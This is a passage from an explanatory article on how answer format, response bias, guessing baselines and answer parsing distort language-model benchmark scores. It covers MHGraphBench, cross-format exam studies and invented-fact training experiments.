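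The other two tasks use chains of two links, or "hops". A drug has one of the three relations to a first disease, which is related to a second. For example, the chain might run from a drug to schizophrenia and then to paranoid schizophrenia. The model sees this chain and has to judge the drug's relation to the second disease. In the *two-hop yes/no* task, it judges whether a given link between the drug and the second disease holds. The graph contains that link in about half of the 1,200 questions. In *two-hop selection*, the model sees the same chains but chooses which relation label fits.

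All answers are single letters. In the yes/no tasks A always means yes and B always means no, which the researchers hoped would weaken any preference for the words themselves. These are the scores of the six strongest models and one weaker one:

| Model | Fact check | Relation prediction | Two-hop yes/no | Two-hop selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.35% | 58.63% | 50.17% | 65.58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.50% | 58.08% | 50.17% | 60.83% |
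| GPT-5-mini | 64.35% | 57.28% | 50.25% | 59.83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.32% | 54.96% | 57.58% | 64.00% |
| GPT-4o | 63.45% | 53.55% | 62.08% | 54.25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.40% | 38.43% | 50.50% | 59.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.25% | 25.70% | 49.33% | 26.17% |

Five of the six strongest models did better on selection than on two-hop yes/no. GPT-4o did worse.

### What a program without knowledge would score

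Random guessing among four options scores 25%, which would put GPT-5.2 about 41 points above chance on selection. But the options are not equally likely to be right. They are relation labels, presumably the same four as in relation prediction, and "none" is right whenever the graph has no link between the drug and the second disease. That should be about half the time, since the selection task uses the same chains as the yes/no task.

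Liu and colleagues don't report what share of the selection questions have a real relation as their answer, but the counts in their appendix are consistent with half. They list 5,216 questions that involve one of the three drug relations. About 773 of these belong to the fact check and a seven-question task about relations, and 2,400 belong to the two-hop yes/no task, which has versions with and without background text. That leaves about 2,043 for relation prediction and selection. If relation prediction uses each of the 844 drug triples once, and half of the 2,400 selection questions (also in two versions) have a real relation as their answer, the two tasks contribute 844 + 1,200 = 2,044.

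A program that always chose "none" would therefore score about 50% on selection. GPT-5.2 scored about 16 points above that, and about 41 points above the 25% expected from random guessing. Corrected for guessing, its score is 0.54 against a 25% baseline but only 0.31 against a 50% baseline. Mistral-7B's 26.17% is about what random guessing would give, and far below the score of the program that always chose "none".

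The same counts imply that "none" is the right answer to about 48% of the relation prediction questions. GPT-5.2 scored 58.63% on that task, about 10 points above the program that always answers "none", and 63.35% on the fact check, 13 points above chance. The two tasks also cover different facts, because about three quarters of the fact-check questions concern genes and proteins and all the relation prediction questions concern drugs. The small gap between these scores is therefore weak evidence of how the form of the question affects the result.

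A high selection score also doesn't show that a model could pick the right drug for a disease from the 345 in the graph. The model already has both the drug and the disease and only has to label the pair, whereas in the ranking tests described earlier it had to find the right entity among many.

### The harder question got the better score

The two-hop selection task requires more than the yes/no task because a model has to know whether there is a link and, if so, which kind. Reading "none" as no and any other label as yes would turn the model's selections into yes/no answers. Every correct selection would then become a correct yes/no answer, but so would some wrong ones, such as choosing "indication" for a contraindication.

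Converted to yes/no answers, GPT-5.2's selections would thus have scored at least 65.58%, 15 points more than its direct answers on the yes/no task. This assumes that the two tasks use matching questions, as their description implies. If so, the yes/no task can't have required more knowledge, so something about how its questions were posed must have lowered the score. The list of options may have made the question clearer, for instance by showing that a contraindication counts as a link.

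GPT-4o's opposite result needs no special explanation. It may often have detected that a link existed and then chosen the wrong label.

Several models probably gave the same answer to nearly every yes/no question, although the scores alone can't prove it. GPT-5-mini scored 50.25%, or 603 of 1,200 questions, and three weaker models all scored 49.75%, or 597. These two numbers add up to exactly 1,200, as they would if 603 questions had one correct answer and 597 had the other, and GPT-5-mini always gave the first while the weaker models always gave the second. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 both got 602 right. A model that guessed at random would have only about a 7% chance of landing within one question of 603, so it is unlikely that GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 all did so by luck.

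GPT-5.2's results need extra caution because two of the reported figures conflict. An appendix gives its accuracy on questions about genes and proteins as 46.0%. Even if it had answered every other fact-check question correctly, its accuracy on the fact-checking task would have been only about 60%, not the reported 63.35%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 show the same pattern on the two-hop tasks without this problem.

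### Measured leanings towards yes or no

A model that always gives one answer may still have useful information in its probabilities. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) showed this with 12 open models in *RBCorr*. They averaged the log-probabilities a model gave to "Yes" and to "No" over 100 sample questions, half with the answer yes and half no. They then subtracted these averages from the model's values on all other questions, which in effect moves a badly placed threshold.

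The largest gain came on simple reading questions, such as whether Julie is in the bedroom after a sentence says she went to the park. The base model, Llama3.1-8B, answered 59.0% correctly before the correction and 87.9% after it. Its assistant version rose from 86.6% to 88.7%. Most of the gap between the two models' raw scores was due to response bias. On four-option exam questions, the correction changed both models' scores by less than one point.

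The 12 models leaned moderately towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency in English with five models and a set of legal texts. Braun first asked the models to choose between two named options, such as whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and then asked whether the clause was valid. The yes/no form raised the number of answers that rejected the first option by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o rejected it 1,265 times out of 3,394 when given both options and 2,145 times when asked for yes or no. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

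The models seem to have leaned towards rejecting the statement they were given, though Braun concludes that they favor the word "no" whatever it means. Some prompts asked whether the model *disagreed* that a clause was valid, so "no" meant valid. A model that stuck to its original judgments would have said "no" to these prompts as often as it had first chosen "Valid", but in English all five said it less often. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, after first choosing "Valid" 2,129 times. Part of the shift may come from the original question, which always listed the same option first.

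*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences in ten recent models. Its questions were about moral dilemmas, so the results measure consistency rather than knowledge. Huang asked each model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, changed the order of the answers, and replaced yes and no with A and B, using each letter for yes in some prompts and for no in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, and nearly all of it came from the answer word and its position. The word hardly affected GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off, but that model still preferred the affirmative answer by 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1 when everything else was balanced.

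Using letters instead of "yes" and "no" can therefore remove one source of bias but leave another. In MHGraphBench, A always meant yes, so a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for answering yes.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) compares three forms of the same question. A model had to answer yes or no, choose between A for yes and B for no, or choose between two full answers. The researchers first sorted the questions by whether the model knew the answer, had it wrong, or said it didn't know. They measured bias toward no as accuracy on questions whose correct answer was no minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer was yes.

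On plain yes/no questions, GPT-4o's lean towards "no" averaged 0.27 when it didn't know the answer and almost zero when it did. The lean on unknown questions disappeared when the model chose between two full answers. The A/B labels reduced it in most cases for all four models except Mistral. A "no" may therefore often mean that the model doesn't know, and removing the lean won't give it the missing fact. But GPT-5.2's selection scores in MHGraphBench suggest that it had at least some relevant knowledge.

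Song and colleagues also found that relevant text in the prompt reduced the bias. This may help explain the results when Liu and colleagues added short descriptions of the drug and the two diseases. GPT-5.2 rose from 50.17% to 61.08% on two-hop yes/no questions, but only from 65.58% to 67.58% on selection. GPT-4.1 rose from 57.58% to 71.42% on yes/no and fell from 64.00% to 61.50% on selection, so yes/no became its higher score. The descriptions could also have supplied facts that the models lacked, so the gains can't be attributed to reduced bias alone.

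Some models lean towards yes and others towards no. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is probable that Savir will be there. By their measure, 15 models leaned towards yes and 14 towards no. Even within one family, Qwen3-0.6B leaned strongly towards yes and Qwen3-4B towards no.

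### Scoring by the worse of the two answers

Hasan and colleagues propose a score, the *competence floor*, that a model can't raise just by giving one answer more often. They compute accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no, and report the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that picks yes or no with equal probability scores about 50%.

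| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is yes | Accuracy when the answer is no | Competence floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8% | 93.8% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Granite3.2-8B | 60.7% | 28.7% | 88.6% | 28.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | 81.8% | 67.5% | 87.1% | 67.5% |

Qwen3-0.6B and Granite3.2-8B have similar overall accuracy but fail on opposite kinds of question. Gemma4-31B had the highest floor, and only nine of the 29 models were above 50%. Some questions were confusing, especially those that began "Does it not follow that", but when Hasan and colleagues left out all negated questions, the number above 50% rose only to ten.

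On MHGraphBench's two-hop yes/no task, a model that always said no would score about 50% on accuracy, as would one that judged each question and was right half the time. The floor would distinguish them because it would be 0 for the model that always said no.

The floor still doesn't reveal hidden knowledge. With its threshold at 0, the imaginary model from the worked calculation has a floor of 50%, the same as a coin flip. A tester would need the model's sensitivity or AUC to tell the two apart. A floor below 50% also doesn't always mean that a model prefers yes or no. Llama3.1-8B scored about 49% when the answer was yes and 47% when it was no, partly because it gave neither answer 14.3% of the time and Hasan and colleagues counted those replies as wrong.

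### Answers that a program fails to read

Unreadable replies could have affected MHGraphBench too. The GPT models replied in up to 120 tokens (pieces of words), and a program searched each reply for a phrase such as "Answer: (B)". If it found none, it looked for an option letter elsewhere in the text. Liu and colleagues warn that a model can lose points this way for reasons unrelated to medicine. For example, a model that is right in 60% of its readable replies would score only 50% if one reply in six were unreadable and counted as wrong.

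The rate of such failures varies widely across other studies. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program that looked for fixed text patterns failed to read 97.6% of the replies from EuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter model on one science test, but none of those from the 9-billion-parameter version. The rate can also depend on the answer format. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) checked groups of answers from a Llama model on a fact-verification dataset. About 14% of the groups contained an invalid answer when the model had to reply with codes, compared with 8% when it replied with labels. A Qwen model almost never gave an invalid answer in either format.

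When a scoring program can't read some answers, the resulting gaps in scores can look like differences in ability. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) compared models' ordinary answers with shorter ones. On science and mathematics questions, the scoring program could read only 49.2% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary answers, but 87.9% of its shorter ones. Some models appeared to improve when they wrote less, partly because the program could read more of their answers.

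Large commercial models usually follow the required answer format. *VMMU* (2025) tested five of them on Vietnamese questions with images and found a readable option letter in 99.33% of replies on average. The GPT models in MHGraphBench may have been equally reliable, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many replies were unreadable.

Parsing is an unlikely cause of the main pattern. Liu and colleagues ran open models locally and compared the probabilities of the option letters, so there were no replies to misread. One of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, still scored 50.50% on two-hop yes/no questions and 59.00% on selection. It would also be a coincidence if unreadable replies had brought GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini almost exactly to the score for always giving the same answer.

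Even when the answer letters are read from probabilities, the scores don't measure only knowledge. With five options, Llama3.1-8B identified the type of an entity, such as a drug or a disease, only 8.39% of the time, while guessing would have scored about 20%. The model is unlikely to have known so little about what a drug is, so the prompt or the letters probably distorted its answers.

### Missing links that may be true

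Liu and colleagues treat a link as unsupported if their part of PrimeKG lacks it, and no experts checked the negatives. This is risky for two-hop questions because the two diseases are related. If the graph records that a drug treats schizophrenia but has no separate entry for paranoid schizophrenia, the test may count "no" as correct when a psychiatrist would say "yes".

Such errors could lower the scores of all the strong models, but they don't readily explain the gap between the two tasks. A model that knew about the missing link would lose a point on the yes/no task for saying yes and another on the selection task for choosing "indication" over "none".

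### What the individual answers would settle

Some of the data needed to choose between these explanations should already exist. Liu and colleagues' code records how often each model answered A, and an accuracy score that weights the two answers equally. If GPT-5.2 answered B to nearly all 1,200 yes/no questions, response bias is the main explanation. If its answers were evenly divided, response bias isn't the main explanation, and the number of unreadable replies matters more.

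It would also help to pair each yes/no answer with the selection for the same chain. If GPT-5.2 often said no to a link and then correctly labeled it a contraindication, the yes/no form was hiding knowledge that the model could use. If it mostly gained points by correctly choosing "none", it may have said yes too readily in the yes/no task.

Other checks would need new work. Researchers could swap the letters, so that A meant no, to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for an answer. For the open models, they could compute AUC from the letter probabilities or apply Bhatt and Ivanova's correction. They would have to estimate that correction separately for each model and prompt, since corrections taken from another model or prompt worked in only about 10% of cases. Psychiatrists could check a sample of the negatives. To test whether the models can rank candidate answers, researchers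 would have to give them a disease and ask which of the graph's 345 drugs treat it.

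## The same exam and reasoning questions as true/false, multiple choice and open answer

The yes/no and selection tasks in the mental-health benchmark both showed the model every possible answer. With exam questions, a tester can also remove the options and have the model write its own answer. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false, multiple-choice and open-answer versions of the same questions.

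### One exam item in twelve versions

They began with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six English and Chinese collections. One of these is MMLU, a widely used test of 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. Four language models screened out questions that make no sense without their options, then rewrote the rest and checked one another's versions. The process left 11,842 items, each in four formats with three paraphrases per format. One chemistry item could look like this:

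| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What is the smallest particle that can be identified as an element: an atom, a proton, an electron or a molecule? |
| True/false | A proton is the smallest particle that can be identified as an element. True or false? |
| Fill-in | The smallest particle that can be identified as an element is (blank). |
| Open question | What is the smallest particle that can be identified as an element? |

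About half of the true/false statements are false because they contain a wrong option. A model counts as solving an item in a given format if it gets at least two of the three paraphrases right. Three other language models mark the written answers by majority vote. This automatic marking agreed with people on about 95% of a sample of 200 replies.

GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model, had these results before any extra training:

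| Format | Items solved | Share of these that it solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 62.6% | 19% |
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 25% |
| Open question | 26.6% | 45% |
| Fill-in | 24.8% | 49% |

GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the items in at least one format but only 12.08% in all four. The last column divides this second figure by the model's score in each format. For multiple choice, this gives 12.08 / 47.69, or 25%, so the model failed three out of four of the items it solved as multiple choice when they appeared in some other format. It can have solved at most 56% of its correct multiple-choice items as open questions, because it solved only 26.6% of all items in that format. Part of this drop is the ordinary difference between recognising an answer and recalling it.

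### What a guesser would score

A model that knows nothing can still solve many of these items. If it guesses each answer independently and is right with probability p, it gets at least two of three paraphrases right with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

On true/false questions p is 1/2, and the formula gives 50%. With four options p is 1/4, and it gives 15.6%. Guessing almost never works on fill-in and open questions, so their share is close to zero. The guesser therefore solves

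1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.156) = 57.8%

of the items in at least one format. The exact figure depends on the questions and on how the model guesses. Some of the source questions have ten options, which would lower it to 51.4%. A guesser that stuck to the same option in all three paraphrases of a four-option question would reach 62.5%.

GLM4-9B's 76.7% is therefore much less impressive than it looks, and it isn't the share of items whose answers the model knows. Guessing also explains why true/false looked like the easiest format. After the usual correction for guessing, GLM4-9B's true/false score falls from 62.6% to 25%, about the same as its scores on open and fill-in questions. Its multiple-choice score falls only to 38%, and would fall less if many of the questions had ten options.

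*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers one explanation for why a model does no better when the question states a possible answer (MCQA is multiple-choice question answering). The study took questions that models had consistently answered correctly and turned each option into a true/false statement. The models accepted between 70.3% and 96.4% of the statements with the right option, but they also often accepted those with a wrong one. So a model can rank the right option first and still have too low a threshold for saying "true".

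Lucky guesses also distort the study's main measure. Liu and colleagues divide the share of items solved in all four formats by the share solved in at least one, and call the result *cross-format robustness*. For GLM4-9B it is 0.158. Now imagine a perfectly consistent model that knows 12.08% of the answers in every format and guesses the rest. It would solve

12.08% + 87.92% × 0.578 = 62.9%

of the items in at least one format, so its robustness would be 0.19, although it never loses a fact when the format changes. If the same model knew 26% of the answers, its robustness would double to 0.38. The measure therefore depends heavily on how much a model knows, and a low value is weak evidence of inconsistency.

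The open questions provide better evidence, because a model can rarely guess the answers. Of the items GLM4-9B solved as open questions, it got more than half wrong in at least one other format. Faulty rewrites can explain only a little of this. Human checkers found that about 92% of a sample of rewrites preserved the intended answer. If the faults were independent, about 8% of items would have a format in which at least two of the three versions were faulty.

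### Training on several formats

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GLM4-9B on 9,476 of the items and tested it on the other 2,366. They varied the formats in the training set, while the test always used all four:

| Training | Size of training set | True/false | Multiple choice | Open question | At least one format | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.6% | 47.7% | 26.6% | 76.7% | 12.08% |
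| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 63.5% | 53.2% | 26.6% | 81.6% | 12.09% |
| A random 30% of items in all formats, the rest as multiple choice | 1.9 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 30.7% | 90.4% | 16.95% |
| Every item in all formats | 4.0 | 77.5% | 52.7% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 19.61% |

The sizes are relative to a set with three multiple-choice paraphrases per item. Training on multiple choice alone improved multiple-choice scores but did not raise the share of items solved in all four formats. Training on a mixed set of the same size raised that share by almost five points, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference.

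This conclusion holds on a measure that guessing affects less. Of the items GLM4-9B solved as open questions, it solved 45% in all four formats before training and 57% after training on every format. After multiple-choice training the figure was still about 45%.

It is less clear what the model learned. Its largest gain was on true/false questions, where the score corrected for guessing rose from 25% to 55%. Some of that gain may come from practice at giving true/false verdicts, as it did for the fine-tuned models that checked triples. The model also barely improved on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult tasks, where training on every format raised true/false accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.3% and open-question accuracy from 23.4% to 24.6%. Many of those tasks test reasoning, so training on exam facts may not have helped much.

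The share of items solved in at least one format is a poor measure of knowledge, as results for two Llama models again show. Llama-3.1-8B reached 90.1% on this measure after training on every format, well above the 74.0% of the untrained Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more of the answers, and the 70B model still solved more items in all four formats, 15.3% against 13.4%. Size made a similar difference in the GLM family, where the untrained 32B version solved 26.0% in all four formats, more than the 9B version did after any of the training.

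### Arithmetic and logic problems

When a true/false statement gives an answer to a reasoning problem, a model can work out its own answer and compare the two. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested five models on such problems. They used 300 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and 300 logic problems from bAbI. A bAbI problem describes people moving around a house and asks, for instance, where the milk was before it was in the bedroom.

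Each problem became a short-answer question, a multiple-choice question and a true/false question. The multiple-choice version had five options, the last of which was "Something else". That option was correct for a fifth of the problems. The true/false version proposed an answer and asked whether it was right, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The results for GSM8K were:

| Model | Short answer | Five options | True/false, right answer proposed | True/false, wrong answer proposed |
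|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 89.5% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 69.7% | 75.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 66.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 58.7% | 54.3% | 98.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.0% | 11.7% | 47.7% | 37.0% |

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B did best when the proposed answer was wrong, probably because the wrong answer was a random number with as many digits as the right one. A model that miscalculates will usually still get a result that differs from the proposed number, so it will answer "false" and be marked correct.

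Simple arithmetic predicts the size of this effect. Suppose a model solves a share s of the problems and says "true" only if its own answer matches the proposed one. It accepts the right answer on that share and rejects almost every wrong one, so its average true/false accuracy is about (1 + s)/2. GPT-4o scored 92% on short answers, so the formula predicts 96%, and its actual average was 95.2%. For GPT-3.5, the formula predicts 89.8%, and the actual average was 86.2%. The usual correction for guessing turns (1 + s)/2 back into s. For these two models, most of the difference between true/false and short answers on GSM8K therefore came from the scoring.

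Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern because it labeled nearly everything "true". GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem on bAbI, where it labeled only 16.3% of the right answers "true".

### Asking for the solution before the verdict

Song and colleagues noticed that models often gave their verdict first and only then worked through the problem. They therefore added an instruction to solve the question before choosing true or false. Averaging the results for right and wrong proposed answers gives these accuracies:

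| Model | GSM8K, no instruction | GSM8K, solve first | bAbI, no instruction | bAbI, solve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 95.3% | 82.3% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 88.3% | 54.5% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 54.2% | 71.3% | 59.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.3% | 47.7% | 40.7% | 48.3% |

The paper gives conflicting scores for Llama-3.2-1B on bAbI without the instruction, and the table uses the one that its other results support.

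The two largest gains had different causes. On bAbI, GPT-3.5 became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It accepted 67.0% of right answers, up from 16.3%, and still accepted few wrong ones, so its sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.5 to 2.1. On GSM8K, Gemma-7B's sensitivity rose only from about 0.8 to 1.1, which would have raised its accuracy from about 66% to 72% with the best threshold each time. Its accuracy actually rose from 54% to 71%, mostly because it stopped answering "true" to almost everything.

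Solving the problem first also made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to wording. When the proposed GSM8K answer was right, the model scored 75.7% if the choices were "True or False" and 49.0% if they were "Yes or No". When told to solve the problem first, it scored 80.3% and 80.0%, respectively.

For Llama-3-8B, however, the instruction lowered accuracy on both sets. The model's reasoning on GSM8K was slightly better with the instruction, so the drop there must have come in the step from reasoning to verdict.

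### Right reasoning with the wrong choice

Song and colleagues could detect such losses because people marked the reasoning separately from the final choice. The reasoning passed only if every step was correct. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 78% to 81% of the GSM8K problems in every format in the results table, but its final accuracy on the true/false and multiple-choice versions ranged from 69.7% to 96.7%.

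Accuracy fell much further when "Something else" was always the correct option. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems but chose correctly on only 16.7%. Gemma-7B reasoned correctly on 54% and chose correctly on 2%. After reaching the right answer, which was not listed, the models often picked the listed number closest to it. GPT-4o, however, chose correctly 97.7% of the time.

Other errors raised scores, because a model could give the correct verdict with incorrect reasoning. When the proposed answer was right, Gemma-7B gave the correct verdict on 98.3% of the GSM8K problems, but its reasoning was correct on only 57%. A tester who saw only the verdicts would have rated Gemma-7B above GPT-4o on those questions.

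### Newer models gain more from seeing the options

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, can also use the answer options in that working. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions, including GSM8K. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were given the options before reasoning than when they answered without them. Nearly every model still did better with options after the researchers added credit for lucky guesses to the open-answer scores.

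Reasoning models picked the option nearest to a wrong result in about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without them, so this explains only part of the difference. The options also contained clues. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above guessing when it was given the options without the question. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-answer performance if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options, so Raman and colleagues recommend separating reasoning from choosing an option.

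The gap persists in models from 2026. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 problems in atmospheric science, once with four options and once with instructions to write a program that computes the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.5% right with the options and 60.0% without them. Correcting for guessing and marking the computed answers more leniently only reduced its gap to 30.8 points. Some of the remaining gap came from faulty answer keys. After Ran and colleagues removed the problems with faulty keys, the gaps for the models they tested were between 12 and 27 points.

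Options can also mislead a model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) used puzzles about what characters believe and found that reasoning models did substantially better without options. With options, they tended to look for ways to justify one of the choices instead of working out the answer step by step. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off did worse without options, falling from 55.7% to 51.0%.

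*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on the same six difficult patient cases, both as multiple choice and as free answers. Of the 42 pass-or-fail verdicts, 16 changed with the format: ten were passes only as free answers and six only as multiple choice. In a case about the neck, one model passed with options and all seven passed without them. Six cases are too few to show which format is harder in general.

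### True/false on a certification exam

Exam writers often write true/false statements whose truth depends on a single word, which makes them harder than statements with a random wrong answer. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on practice questions about Scrum, a common method of organizing teamwork in software development. Averaged over the models and three kinds of prompt, accuracy was about 87.5% on true/false questions, 88.2% on questions with several right answers and 94.5% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer.

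True/false questions had the lowest score, even though a guess is most likely to be correct in that format. All three models accepted the statement that the Product Owner is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. This is a common view in the industry, but the correct answer in the key is "false" because the official guide makes the whole team responsible.

The comparison used only 32 questions per format, and the questions differed between formats. A seven-point gap is about two questions out of 32, so a few tricky statements could account for it.

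### When the format changes which model wins

A format that raises every model's score by the same amount would do little harm to comparisons between models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found something close to this when it compared 850 answers from six models to news questions asked with and without answer options. Accuracy fell without the options, by about 15% for GPT-5, but the models stayed in the same order.

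On the atmospheric science problems, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored higher than GPT-5.5 with answer options (88.1% to 80.1%) but lower without them (43.3% to 49.6%).

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAVINCI-LLM*, found a smaller reversal on MMLU. They first scored models by likelihood, a form of candidate ranking that compares the probabilities a model gives to the options without asking it to write anything. With this scoring, OLMo-2-7B led Qwen-2.5-3B by 0.2 points. When the models had to write out their reasoning and an answer, Qwen-2.5-3B led by 2.9 points.

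Qin and colleagues think that Qwen's early training included more questions with answers, which taught it to turn its knowledge into explicit replies. They did not test this by varying the two models' training. The written test also let the models reason step by step, so Qwen may simply have been better at reasoning. A lead of 0.2 points is close to a tie, at about 30 questions out of almost 16,000. The shift of 3.1 points between the two methods is better evidence that the methods measure different abilities. Qin and colleagues recommend likelihood scoring for models that will rank or score texts, and written answers for models that will answer people's questions.

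## Learning to recognise a fact before being able to state it

Qin and colleagues' suggestion that training explains such reversals is hard to test on finished models, because researchers rarely know how often a model has read a given fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) avoided this problem by inventing facts and teaching them to models. They were looking for a *generation-verification gap*, where a model can judge whether an answer is right but can't produce the right answer itself.

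### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues used language models to invent 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of the 150 facts is that Hoibalbali cures an imaginary disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. These facts cannot be in any model's earlier training data, so the researchers control how often each model is trained on them. They wrote ten differently worded training sentences for every fact.

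The models were trained only on these sentences, not on the test questions. In the generation test, a model had to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. In the verification test, it was given the same question with the answer "Hoibalbali" and had to say whether the answer was correct. In another version, it had to say whether the answer was *incorrect*, so a model that always replied "true" would get one of the two wrong.

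The researchers trained eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). In the first phase, each model learned the invented facts. In the second, it trained on unrelated facts. In a separate third phase, the researchers took a model that had learned the invented facts and trained it on sentences with a changed answer.

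### Scoring answers and verdicts

*Generation utility* is the average probability that a model gives the right answer. *Verification utility* also depends on the people asking. If α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong,

verification utility = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer).

Davidson and colleagues then subtract the score of the best constant answer, which is the larger of α and 1 − α.

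GPT-5.4's results on basketball scores from around 2013 show why the subtraction matters. The model accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If half of the proposals are wrong, its verification utility is 0.84, or 0.34 after the subtraction. If only one in ten is wrong, the utility is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.81,

but always saying yes would earn 0.90, so the corrected figure is −0.09. A user in the second situation would do better to believe every proposal than to ask the model.

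### Learning, forgetting and updating

All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. For a time, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but in the smallest version of Phi-4 it lasted throughout training. The training loss, the error measure developers normally watch, did not reveal the gap, because it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

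In the second phase, the models trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Their ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then leveled off. This plateau was higher in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a similar pattern with real facts. After researchers fine-tuned a model on questions from one specialist field, its score on open trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. But the multiple-choice tests used different questions, so this comparison is weaker than one that tests the same facts in both formats.

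How much a model forgets also depends on the later training material. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when each fact had been taught by repeating the same statement, and 46% when each had been taught through varied examples. A further experiment showed that the wording of the *later* facts caused this difference. Facts the model could no longer use often still affected its probabilities.

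In the third phase, after the answer changed in all the training sentences, the models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one. But when Davidson and colleagues asked about each answer separately, the models confirmed both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

Models don't always switch completely to generating the new answer. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that another Qwen model with 4 billion parameters still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions after a common form of fine-tuning.

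### Two yeses but only one first place

Davidson and colleagues did not ask the models to rank candidates, but a ranking would probably not have shown whether a model still accepted the old answer after an update. Suppose the new answer has a score of 3, the old one has a score of 2, and the threshold for a yes is 1.5. The model would answer yes to both, but a ranking would put the new answer first and the old one second, so Hits@1 would record a perfect update. The old answer's second place wouldn't reveal the problem either, because some answer has to come second even if the model would answer no to it.

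A yes/no test would also miss the problem if the tester asked only about the new answer. The tester has to ask about the old answer too, and count "no" as the correct response.

Whether "no" is the right reply to a question about the old answer depends on the relation. A country normally has one capital at a time, but a disease can have two cures. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the training sentences never stated that the old answer had become false, so a model that had read about two cures for Blue Striped Axzazari could reasonably accept both. Asking about a third invented cure that appeared in no training sentence would also help. If the models accepted that too, their accepting the first two would be weak evidence about whether they had updated.

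### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether large commercial models show the same pattern, using three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024. Closing values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, get the most web coverage, followed by NBA basketball scores and then winning lottery numbers. The researchers created wrong values close to the right ones by changing a closing value by up to 2%, a basketball score by up to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers by up to 20.

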